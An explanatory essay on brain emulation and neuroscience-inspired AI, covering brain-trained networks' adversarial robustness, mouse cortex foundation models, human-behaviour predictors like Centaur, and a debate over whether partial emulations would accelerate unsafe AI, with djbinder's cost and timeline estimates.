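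Another early success may have been overstated. In the results Mineault and colleagues collected, the largest gain in accuracy under attack, 37%, came from a network whose first stage imitated a monkey's visual cortex. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) wanted to include seven models of this type in the comparison in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, but the standard set of attacks would not run on them. Most attacks follow a network's gradients, which show how small changes to the image affect the output, and in these models the gradients were altered or hidden. An attack that fails for this reason makes a network look more robust than it is. Among the 118 models that Hoak and colleagues could test, similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness.

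The best evidence that training on brain data helps comes from studies of people. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used functional MRI scans of volunteers looking at thousands of photographs to train seven networks, each to match a different region along the pathway that the brain uses to recognise objects. Networks matched to later regions were better at resisting five kinds of attack. Networks trained on brain responses paired with the wrong pictures gained no such benefit, so the improvement depended on the brain's response to each image. The brain-trained networks also relied more on an object's shape and less on its texture, as people do.

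Nobody yet knows why training on brain data makes networks more robust. One explanation was that it steers them away from fine detail and towards the coarser patterns that people use. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the robust networks relied more on a middle range of detail that matters for human recognition, with a correlation of 0.98 between this reliance and robustness. But networks trained directly to use that range became no more robust, and some became less so. Engineers therefore can't yet isolate what makes brain data useful and train for it without brain scans.

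The gains look smaller beside those from adversarial training, the standard defence, in which developers attack a network during training and teach it the right answers. Mineault and colleagues compared the two in a simulation where a robust "teacher" network stood in for the brain. With the least training data, an ordinary student network got 45% right under attack, one that also matched the teacher's internal activity got 62%, and one with adversarial training got 68%. Using both methods added at most one percentage point to adversarial training alone, which a developer could also gain by roughly doubling the computing power. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, suggest that such networks may match the robustness of the corresponding neurons in the brain. If so, there may be little robustness left to copy, at least from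 single neurons.

A network can also resist adversarial attacks without classifying images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. They used a search algorithm to make 1,008 images that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier predicted their choices 49 to 51% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85 to 87% of the time.

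The first of those figures is less damning than it sounds, because the four classifiers had to average about 50%. Each image was made so that two of them disagreed, and a person could agree with only one. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with a participant 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. None of the classifiers had been trained on brain data, so networks like those of Shao, Ma and colleagues might agree with people more often. Their developers would have to test this directly, since resistance to attack doesn't establish it.

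### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

The most impressive sensory digital twin so far comes from MICrONS, the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict the activity of a mouse's neurons while the mouse watched a film. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the network was trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons. One part of the network calculates what reaches the retina, based on the direction of the mouse's gaze, and another tracks the animal's behaviour, such as its running speed. A shared core then processes the film, and a final stage turns the core's output into a prediction for each neuron.

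The core also works for mice that were not in its training data. According to Mineault and colleagues, using the core with 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes would have given without it. Wang and colleagues found that the model could predict responses to still images and noise patterns after training only on natural films. It also predicted facts about the neurons' anatomy, which the training data did not include. This suggests that the model captures something real about how the cortex is organised. Researchers can also run experiments on the model that would be slow or impossible in an animal. For example, *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) probes each stage of the model with test patterns to look for counterparts in the mouse's visual system.

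But the model is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because it learned from the neurons' activity rather than from the wiring between them. It contains no memories of any particular mouse and can't decide to do anything. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) raises the general worry that models like this may rely on statistical regularities without capturing the causes behind them.

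Better predictions will require much more data. Across ten earlier studies, Mineault and colleagues found that the share of a neuron's predictable activity that a model captures follows

share = σ(a log t + c),

where t is the recording time, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants for each brain area. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of t moves a model the same distance along the curve, so the last improvements are the most expensive. Capturing 80% would take about 8 hours of recording in the mouse's primary visual cortex and 26 hours in V4, a later visual area in macaques. A typical session with implanted probes lasts three or four hours at most. These estimates also assume that the test images resemble the training images.

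Datasets of brain recordings are growing quickly. *OmniMouse* (2026) studies how mouse brain models improve when trained on up to 150 billion "neural tokens", the small units into which the recordings are divided. Human data of this kind hardly exist, because surgeons rarely have a reason to put electrodes in a person's visual cortex. Each point in a functional MRI scan averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and Mineault and colleagues note that many different models can fit such scans equally well.

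### Predicting people without looking at their brains

Predicting what people do may not require recording their brains. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues built by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the results of psychology experiments. The training set covered 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given a text that explains the task and lists one participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. For example, the participant might be choosing between two slot machines and learning which pays better.

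In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data. It also predicted choices well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or structure. Most psychological models handle only one kind of task, so Centaur is an advance in prediction.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way a mind does. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the task instructions with an order to always choose the same option. Someone who understood the order would have obeyed it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the sequence of choices, so its success on familiar tasks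 doesn't show that it would predict people's behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

Centaur predicts people in general, with some adjustment for the participant's earlier choices. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford, tried to predict individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. These simulated people, or agents, matched the real people's answers about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Agents given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on this relative measure.

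The interviews therefore helped a good deal, and two hours of conversation cost far less than a useful brain scan. However, the agents were worse at predicting behaviour in economic games, where their predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's actual behaviour after the same kind of correction. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with power would care much more about behaviour than about survey answers. A two-hour interview also doesn't show how the person would act as software that could copy itself.

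### Copies that last for seconds

Some people who follow emulation research expect brain data to lead to something between these predictors and a digital person. Researchers would record many people's brains and behaviour in detail and train a network to predict what comes next. The result might act as a particular person would for perhaps 30 seconds before its behaviour diverged from theirs. Users would restart it from the same snapshot for every task.

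One copy would be of little use, but many could consult one another. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an idealised version of this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A copy that receives a hard question can break it into easier ones and pass them to other copies, which can do the same. If every copy consults ten others and the chain goes six levels down, the number of copies is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111.

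Together the copies would do more than a year of thinking, but each would think for only 30 seconds. In that time, a copy reading at an ordinary speed could read at most 120 words, with no time left to answer. The scheme depends on factored cognition, the unproven idea that might have made Dalrymple's frozen uploads useful, and it would have to split the work into much smaller pieces than his scheme did.

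It would be natural to lengthen t instead, but a copy that is accurate for seconds may not be accurate for long. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of getting through any 30-second stretch without departing from what the person might have done. An eight-hour day has 960 such stretches, so its chance of getting through the day is

0.999⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 38%,

and its chance of getting through a month of working days is close to zero. This is too pessimistic if the copy can recover from its slips, as people do. It is too optimistic if each slip changes what the copy thinks about next and makes further slips more likely.

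A smaller error rate wouldn't enable the copy to learn, an ability Dalrymple's uploads also lacked. Months of thought depend on slow changes in the brain, but these changes have little effect on what the brain does in the next half-minute, so a network trained to predict only that half-minute is unlikely to learn them. Longer recordings would help, but the best single-neuron sessions last only hours. Doctors record some epilepsy patients for a week at a time, but the electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. Developers could add an ordinary machine-learning algorithm, but the copy would then learn in a way that no human does.

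By METR's measurements, public AI models can already manage far longer tasks than thirty-second copies could, so nobody would need the copies for their ability. People would build them because they trusted the judgement of the person copied. The copies might be useful for checking an AI system's decisions, if someone could condense each decision to a few dozen words without leaving out whatever was wrong with it.

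### What brain data adds to human writing

Language models have learned from trillions of words in which people describe their reasoning, feelings and moral views. Mineault and colleagues accept that brain data must add something to this, and suggest that it might provide information more efficiently than behaviour does, or provide information that behaviour doesn't reveal.

Brain data is unlikely to become cheaper than behavioural data soon. By one set of estimates, speech conveys about 39 bits a second, while the best methods for decoding the brain get about 13 from implants and 7 from functional MRI. Reznik and colleagues paid their online participants $12 an hour. At that rate, if an hour in a scanner cost $600, a dollar spent recording speech would buy about 280 times as much information as a dollar spent on functional MRI.

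Behavioural data can also include richer judgements than simple labels, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out or how sure a person is of an answer. Mineault and colleagues report that vision models fine-tuned on such judgements organise images more as people do and perform better on unfamiliar ones.

The better argument for brain data, as for brain-computer interfaces, is that it might reveal what people can't or won't report. Mineault and colleagues give intent, malice, trust and moral judgement as examples. In early work, speech models fine-tuned on scans of people listening to stories became better at tasks that depend on meaning. But in the experiment closest to the safety goal, researchers fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. There may have been too little data, as Mineault and colleagues suggest, or the scans may have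 contained nothing useful that the models hadn't already learned from text.

A better experiment would train three copies of a language model: one on the scans, one on the same scans matched to the wrong questions, and one on the same people's spoken explanations of their decisions. It would then test all three on moral problems unlike those in training. The scans would be worth their cost only if the first copy clearly beat the third. The mouse study shows why such comparisons matter, since its benefit seemed for five years to come from the brain data.

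Even a clear success would not show that the model cared about what it had learned. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that systems built to model emotion or social understanding could be used to manipulate people. Innate drives may be closer to what an AI would need to care, but they depend on deep brain structures that most of these recordings miss.

Schons was first drawn to emulation by the hope that AI models might act more in line with human values if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from brains. The NeuroAI roadmap is based on a similar hope. Schons is now less certain of this and puts more weight on other benefits, such as testing treatments for mental illness on a brain model before trying them on people. Schons also hopes that emulations will help scientists discover how the brain computes and use its methods elsewhere,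 though that is also a route to brain-inspired AI.

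## The case that partial emulations would speed up unsafe AI

AI developers could also use anything scientists learn about how the brain computes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats emulation and brain-inspired AI as coupled technologies, meaning that work towards one tends to produce the other. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises the point, people who try to build an emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead.

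Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, expects cruder methods to produce a distorted, roughly human mind before anyone can copy a person perfectly. He thinks emulation research will probably contribute to brain-inspired AI even earlier. Such AI is easier to build because an emulation has to reproduce one brain in detail, while an AI developer might need only a few basic principles and could ignore the messy biological details.

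Bostrom disliked this route because programmers could succeed without understanding what they had built. He preferred a mathematical approach that would require them to understand it. According to Eth, Bostrom considered brain-inspired AGI less safe than either emulation or AGI built from scratch.

That ranking is less convincing now, because AI companies didn't take the mathematical route, and a brain-inspired system might be no harder to understand than the ones they have built. The main remaining worry is that brain research could bring dangerous AI sooner.

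It would be hard to stop people and findings from moving between brain emulation and AI research. The opening post of the forum thread *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicted that some people would work in both fields during their careers, and that AI developers would simplify each new finding until it ran on much less computing power. Employers would similarly alter finished emulations to make them work harder, until they were no longer copies of anyone.

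### Parts before the whole

In a 2026 essay, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops this worry into a full argument that emulation research is net harmful. He thinks a finished emulation would probably be worth the risk of giving someone so much power, because the emulated person could make themselves more intelligent and then perhaps stop AGI from killing everyone. But he objects to what researchers would have to make before they could emulate a person.

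A human emulation needs accurate models of many things, including how neurons fire, how synapses change over minutes, how gene activity alters a cell over hours and how cells grow new branches. Some of these are much harder to model than others. Brain regions near the surface are easier to study than deep ones, and common cell types are easier to study than rare ones. A good model of a circuit that repeats all over the cortex also covers more tissue than a model of a circuit that occurs only once. Researchers will therefore solve some parts years before others, and will have partial emulations long before a whole one.

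Benson-Tilsen would count even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, if it captured something that makes brains powerful. He also worries about the tools for making such models. To skip the partial-emulation stage, a project would have to learn nothing usable during the first 95% of its work and everything at the end. He can imagine a scanner that produced no data until it was finished, but sees no reason to expect one.

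The partial models that exist so far, such as Shiu's fly brain, don't seem to have helped AI developers. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer them much. He may be right, but this means that the lack of help so far can't count as evidence against his argument, since he expects the danger to appear only as whole-brain emulation gets close.

### Filling the gaps by training

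A project that understands some parts of the brain and not others will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. Let k stand for the parts it has measured and u for the parts it has left adjustable. Training then looks for the u that minimises

L(k, u),

where L is the model's error on some task. Researchers already do this with flies. In 2024 Lappalainen and colleagues set the parameters of a fly model by training it to perform a task, and Cowley and colleagues trained theirs to match the animal's behaviour.

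Most of the values of u that fit well won't resemble what the brain does. It's also much easier to score a model on getting a job done than on doing it as a decent person would. Training therefore adds ability quickly, but human character slowly or not at all. Benson-Tilsen imagines such a model drifting away from its original as it is gradually taken over by learning rules that no human has.

An emulation project would consider this drift a failure, but an AI company might not care. Once the project had shown that the method works, the company could take the parts copied from the brain, train the rest for whatever its customers wanted, and do the same with better parts as they became available.

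If Byrnes is right that the cortex is easier to understand than the steering system, the first powerful partial emulation would probably be a model of the cortex without human drives.

Human character also seems to require getting nearly everything right. Benson-Tilsen suspects that many separate features of the brain are each necessary for a person to be safe to run as software. He concludes that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that only almost complete success would be good. Suppose a finished emulation would do an amount of good B, the partial ones would do an amount of harm H on the way, and s is the chance of finishing in time. The research is worth doing only if

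s × B > H.

If the benefit of success is ten times the harm from partial emulations, the chance of success has to exceed 10% to justify the work. With the most favourable dates for emulation and AI, the illustrative chance was 7%, which would not be enough. But if the harm is very small, even a slim chance of success could justify the work.

### Why secrecy and pure copying don't solve it

Benson-Tilsen thinks it is implausible that a project could keep its partial emulations to itself until it had a whole one, because the research would be so large and take so long. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing anyone had ever made. By djbinder's estimate, scanning one human brain in a year would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, including those who build the microscopes. Some of them would eventually take jobs elsewhere, and rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that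 a method works.

GMcGowan suggested copying the brain while trying not to understand it. Real projects can't work that way, because they have to leave out most of the brain's detail, which means learning which details matter. To copy blindly, a project would need a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all. It could then disband without publishing anything if the copy didn't run. A reusable model of a small piece of cortex would save an emulation project an enormous amount of labour, but it is also what an AI company would most like to have. The technology for copying a whole brain could also copy a useful piece of one sooner.

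Someone might instead leave out the learning rules, as Dalrymple's plan did, to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation would be like a person who can think for only a minute, and about as useful as existing language models. He acknowledges that he could be wrong about this, because an emulation of the brain's electrical activity might be both useful and fairly easy to build.

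### What Byrnes accepts and what he rejects

Byrnes agrees with the essay's main claim. If someone announced a project to emulate human beings and gave no details, he would guess it was harmful. But he thinks the argument is too general and that mapping brains is an exception.

One of his reasons is that neuroscientists would learn little new about the cortex from a whole-brain map. They have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, along with the MICrONS map and atlases of gene activity in each cell type. A small laboratory can study a patch of cortex in detail on an ordinary grant, so a large project is unlikely to measure anything about such a patch that small ones haven't already.

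He also points out that a connectome is only a snapshot of what an animal has learned, and language models are already excellent at applying existing knowledge. It would be more useful for them to copy how the brain figures out something new, which a snapshot doesn't show. This argument is persuasive for a map of one mouse, but would be less so for a series of maps of animals killed at different stages of learning the same task, because differences between the maps might show how learning changes the wiring.

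Byrnes argues that it would be hopelessly slow for a company to run a copied cortex without understanding it. He says that even the fastest computer available can't play the 1972 video game *Pong* at normal speed if it simulates the chip one transistor at a time. You have to understand the chip's logic and write an efficient program that follows it. This makes a published connectome look less dangerous but a full emulation project look more dangerous. If emulators can't succeed without understanding the cortex's algorithm, they will have to discover it, and that algorithm is what AI developers want.

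Byrnes is less worried about research on the steering system, because AGI doesn't depend on it. He harshly criticizes alignment researchers who publish an idea because alignment requires it, without noticing that AGI requires it too. Someone would have found that idea before AGI arrived anyway, so publishing it early only brings AGI closer.

Benson-Tilsen is unsure about connectomes. He accepts that the existing mouse data weaken his worry, but he thinks the human cortex might contain something the mouse's lacks, and that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier. He also distrusts weighing projects one by one. He says people have often claimed their work would speed up AI a little and make it much safer, with bad results that the funders who believed them couldn't tell in advance. He compares a funder to a buyer on a used-car lot, where one of the cars is probably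 a good deal but the buyer can't tell which.

He also doubts the benefits, because research that stays safe by avoiding the question of how intelligence works probably won't explain what a very intelligent mind ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this asks too much, since parents can't predict what their children will do with the world either, and a good disposition may be the most anyone can aim for. Byrnes agrees that speeding up AI should count heavily against research, but not so heavily that no benefit could outweigh it.

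### Emulating animals first

One commenter on the essay defended emulation by arguing that its progress is easy to check. A sensible project would start with flies, then mice, then perhaps small primates. Ordinary scientists can quickly test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse. By contrast, people trying to make humans more intelligent may have to wait years to see how the children turn out, and nobody knows how to test whether a superintelligence is aligned. The commenter added that an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence, however long it ran.

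Benson-Tilsen worries that other people could take the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train the result. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, but AI companies have enlarged their models by hundreds of times since 2019, so the scale wouldn't deter them. Nobody knows whether a giant mouse cortex would be clever. The commenter's argument is about whether the emulation is accurate, but an accurate emulation would be more useful to an AI company than an inaccurate one.

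The same commenter thought the leaks wouldn't matter, because AI companies are improving their models quickly without help from neuroscience. They argued that a ban on AGI research would forbid anyone from using what leaked, and that without a ban the companies would reach superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replied that leaks would matter most under a ban. Theoretical work is harder to track than large data centres, and an algorithm that needs little computing power could undermine a ban that was otherwise working.

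He also thinks the commenter's position contradicts itself. An emulated person could save the world only by having some important ability that AI lacks, but the project would have put that ability into a computer before it finished, where AI developers could get at it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants emulations for their intelligence, but a weaker one to Salamon and Shulman, who wanted them for their human motives. An emulation no cleverer than existing AI could still be worth having if people had better reasons to trust it.

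The commenter also argued that a perfect scan of a brain might not produce a theory of intelligence, since developers can inspect every number inside a language model and still have no such theory. That seems true, but Benson-Tilsen's scenario doesn't require a theory, because the AI company only has to copy a component and train it.

### An estimate of about one day

In the 2026 memo, djbinder also tried to work out how much harm the research would do. Suppose AGI is N years away, and that a fraction F of the progress towards it comes from neuroscience that studies how the brain computes. The world spends S a year on that kind of neuroscience, and a funder adds C for emulation. Neuroscience then contributes F × N years of progress, of which the funder pays for a share C / (N × S). So AGI arrives sooner by

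F × N × C / (N × S) = F × C / S years.

The distance to AGI cancels out. For a C of $100 million, djbinder's figures are:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience (C / S) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo's estimate of F is based partly on a list of 20 major innovations in deep learning, and its single most likely value is zero. By djbinder's count, neuroscience directly caused two of the innovations: the idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that recognise images. It had a weak connection to five more and none to the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the neuroscience on the list is old, and its contribution in the last five years looks negligible.

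Spending gives a rough check. AI companies and laboratories spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research, compared with $2 billion to $4 billion spent on the relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. Companies do neglect basic research that might take decades to pay off, but djbinder doubts that they neglect it on this scale. The table uses a smaller figure for neuroscience, $1 billion to $2 billion. Using the larger figure would roughly halve the estimates.

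All this assumes that neuroscience helps AI steadily. The memo also considers a rare breakthrough, in which current methods stall and the missing idea is found in the brain. If this has a 20% chance of happening in a decade and would save five years, the expected saving is one year per decade, so F is 10%. At the central value of C / S, $100 million then brings AGI forward by 2.6 days on average.

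That average of 2.6 days is misleading because the money would have about one chance in 700 of bringing AGI five years closer, and would otherwise do nothing. A funder might reasonably accept those odds, but should know what they are.

The memo also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI developers as much as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen's argument implies that emulation helps them more than average, because it can't succeed without the brain's learning rules. The next table shows what happens if emulation research is ten times as useful to AI developers as typical neuroscience, and if current AI methods stall so badly that half of all further progress has to come from studying the brain. Both numbers are illustrative.

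| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | Days lost if emulation research is typical | Days lost if it is ten times as useful to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.8 | 8 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 26 |
| 50%, after a stall | 13 | 128 |

Speeding up AI by four months for $100 million would be a serious harm. METR's measurements show no sign of a stall, so the top row is the better guide for now. But a long stall is also one of the few ways emulation could arrive before AGI, so advocates can't rely on the one-day estimate while hoping that emulation comes first. Emulation research does almost no harm if AI keeps improving without insights from the brain, but then it finishes too late. A stall or a government halt would give emulation time to succeed, but would also make its partial results much more dangerous.

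### Who is looking for the brain's algorithms

Some well-funded groups are now deliberately trying to take methods from the brain. Flourish, a start-up, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos and Alphabet's venture arm, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). It is reverse-engineering real neurons and promises AI that needs only as much power as a laptop, instead of a server rack.

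The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, is pursuing what it openly calls brain-inspired AGI. In December 2025 it committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme led by Doris Tsao, who is known for work on how the brain recognises faces (Astera, 2025). Two months later McCaleb (2026) announced that Dileep George had joined from Google DeepMind to lead the AGI work, and promised that work over $1 billion over the coming decade, though the two sums may overlap. The neuroscience and AGI teams are to work closely together. Astera expects to use principles found in the brain to guide its AI models, and to use the models to test its theories of the brain.

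Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists questions its AI researchers want to answer, including how an agent keeps learning from experience, how it works out which of its actions earned a reward, and what engineers can discover about learning from little data by studying the structure of the neocortex. The neocortex is the part of the brain that Byrnes would leave until last. Astera has an open science policy, so other developers could use what it finds.

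The Enigma Project at Stanford has a similar aim. Its co-founder Andreas Tolias combines large-scale recordings with machine learning to decode the brain's algorithms and design AI from them, according to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*.

Tolias hopes that such AI will be easier to interpret, and McCaleb hopes it will be more naturally aligned with how people think. Byrnes has often heard such claims. Almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful says the work is good for safety, and he believes most of them are sincere but wrong. A system that learns as efficiently as a person would not necessarily care about people.

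These groups make emulation's own contribution look small. Flourish's $500 million is at least a quarter of what djbinder thinks the world spends each year on relevant neuroscience, while emulation gets perhaps a few tens of millions. But these groups also have the money and skill to exploit a useful partial emulation immediately. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think their existence excuses adding to the danger, with one exception. If such a group had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet used them to build AGI, he thinks an emulation project would have little left to give away, and racing to finish a human emulation might make sense.

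### Delay or alignment

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both want AGI to come later and alignment to be solved, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it a good deal further. As a deliberately rough example, he says he would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within a decade.

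Byrnes, who expects to have less time, thinks a permanent halt would mean shutting down basic AI research everywhere on Earth. He notes that governments still don't police basic research that might let someone make a super-plague in a garage. Since he thinks AGI will come sooner or later, he would give up a little time for better alignment research.

A simple calculation shows how much hangs on this. If research raises the chance of solving alignment by g percentage points and brings AGI forward by d years, and each year of delay is worth v percentage points, the research is worthwhile when

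g > v × d.

The earlier guess was that the $150 million mapping project might add 0.2 points. At djbinder's central estimate, the project would bring AI forward by a little over a day, so a year of delay would have to be worth about 60 points before the project did more harm than good, and hardly anyone values delay that highly. At the worst figure in the table of illustrations, the project would bring AI forward by about six months, and it would do net harm if a year of delay were worth even half a point.

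So two people who agree about the value of delay could still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much AI developers can still learn from the brain. Flourish and Astera may help settle this disagreement. If either trains a system with a learning rule taken from the cortex and it clearly beats conventional AI at the same cost, the one-day estimate will look far too low. If they spend their money over the next decade and find nothing AI developers want, Benson-Tilsen's fear will be much harder to justify.

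## Emulations built after AI arrives, and what early funding would buy

If AGI comes first, it could still build emulations, which people might then put to work before anyone builds superintelligence. The most careful study of this possibility is the memo behind the one-day estimate, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which djbinder posted on LessWrong on 28 April 2026. The username almost certainly belongs to Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Both djbinder's forum profile and AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* list a doctorate in physics, work at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap, and a later move to Open Philanthropy.

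He wrote the memo with a lot of help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. He says the ideas are his own and that he edited the main text extensively, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain most of the cost calculations. At least one of these calculations is wrong, because it gives a cubic-millimetre block of brain tissue sides of 16 centimetres after sixteenfold expansion, when they would be 16 millimetres. The blocks in preparation at any moment would therefore fill two or three buckets, not the 10 to 20 rooms in the appendix. The error doesn't affect his conclusions, but it's a reason to check the other figures.

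### Why AGI would still need about a year

An AGI could design the experiments, trace the neurons and write the software, but djbinder expects the physical steps to set the pace.

| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the brain's learning rules | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
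| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation, then the number of microscopes |

The steps have to happen mostly in this order. djbinder thinks the job might take six months with a little overlap, about $10 billion of equipment and no failures. He considers more than a year realistic, and a cautious project might try monkeys before a person. Scanning a human brain in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't exist yet, so factories would have to start making them while the neurons were still growing.

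Even a year may be too short, because djbinder assumes that superintelligent AI removes every delay that isn't physical, and a halt meant to prevent superintelligence would leave the work to something weaker. Checking the result also takes time. If an emulation runs at five times human speed, testing whether its judgement holds up for five subjective years takes another year.

A superintelligence might invent a better way to scan a brain, perhaps even a living one. djbinder doubts it, though he admits he hasn't tried very hard to think of one. He estimates that a description of a brain's synapses would take up about 2 petabytes, and suspects that nothing could carry that much data out of a living brain without damaging it. However, the real obstacle is reading details 15 nanometres across through centimetres of living tissue, not the amount of data. Spread over a year, 2 petabytes comes to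 about 540 megabits a second, which a fast home internet connection can handle.

### Twenty thousand chips for one person

The calculation of running costs starts with a model from Zanichelli and colleagues that updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second. Each update of a synapse takes about eight arithmetical operations, and a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so the total is

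170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add only about 2%. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do 67 trillion of these operations a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 chips. The H100 is much faster at the dense arithmetic that AI models use, but a brain simulation can't take advantage of that. Fetching each synapse from memory 10,000 times a second is slower than the arithmetic, and raises the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million.

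Almost all of this work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second and nothing happens at the synapse in more than 99.9% of updates. A better program would update each synapse only when a spike arrived, calculating in one step how the synapse had changed since the last spike. In principle, this cuts the work on synapses about 800-fold. But the neurons still need constant updating, and chips are slow at fetching scattered data, so djbinder expects the whole simulation to run 10 to 50 times faster. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed, and adding learning rules roughly halves it. The emulation then needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which 5,000 chips could supply.

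However, the chips also have to store the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. With learning rules, this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 chips.

To get down to his central figure of 20,000, djbinder assumes that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses.

| Case | Synapses deleted | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost an hour |
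|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Central | A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Optimistic | Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such deletions, and some of what makes a person who they are may depend on weak synapses. Until someone tests this, the pessimistic row is the safer estimate for a faithful copy. A purpose-built machine, however, could have more memory per chip. If it needed only the 5,000 chips that the arithmetic requires, it would cost about $10,000 an hour, though it would run no faster than a person.

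The costs are based on a chip rental price of $2 an hour. A surge in demand for chips would raise that price, while a ban on training larger AI models would probably lower it.

### Why it could run only five times faster than a person

Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds of the brain's time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. To run at s times the speed of a person, the computer must finish each step in 100/s microseconds.

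If the emulation runs on 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, a step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the updates. Adding chips would help somewhat, because each would have fewer neurons to update. But sending a message between chips and getting a reply takes about a microsecond, which is as long as the entire step at a hundred times human speed.

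Salamon and Shulman imagined emulations turning a four-year lead into 4,000 years of research. At five times human speed, the same lead gives

5 × 4 = 20 subjective years.

If building the emulation used up the first of those four years, only 15 would be left.

A project could still run many copies at once. djbinder takes his figures for the world's AI chip supply from the AI 2027 scenario, which projected 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. One per cent of that supply would run 20 emulations at the end of 2026 and 50 a year later. Twenty emulations at five times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 people and cost about $7 billion a year. At djbinder's rate of $200 an hour, 100 senior researchers would cost about $40 million a year.

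### Cheaper workers, human and artificial

An hour of an emulation's work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed, which is 40 to 200 times as much as hiring the original person. The emulation would also need to sleep, and would occupy the same chips while sleeping. Restarting it from a rested state would avoid that cost but erase the day's learning.

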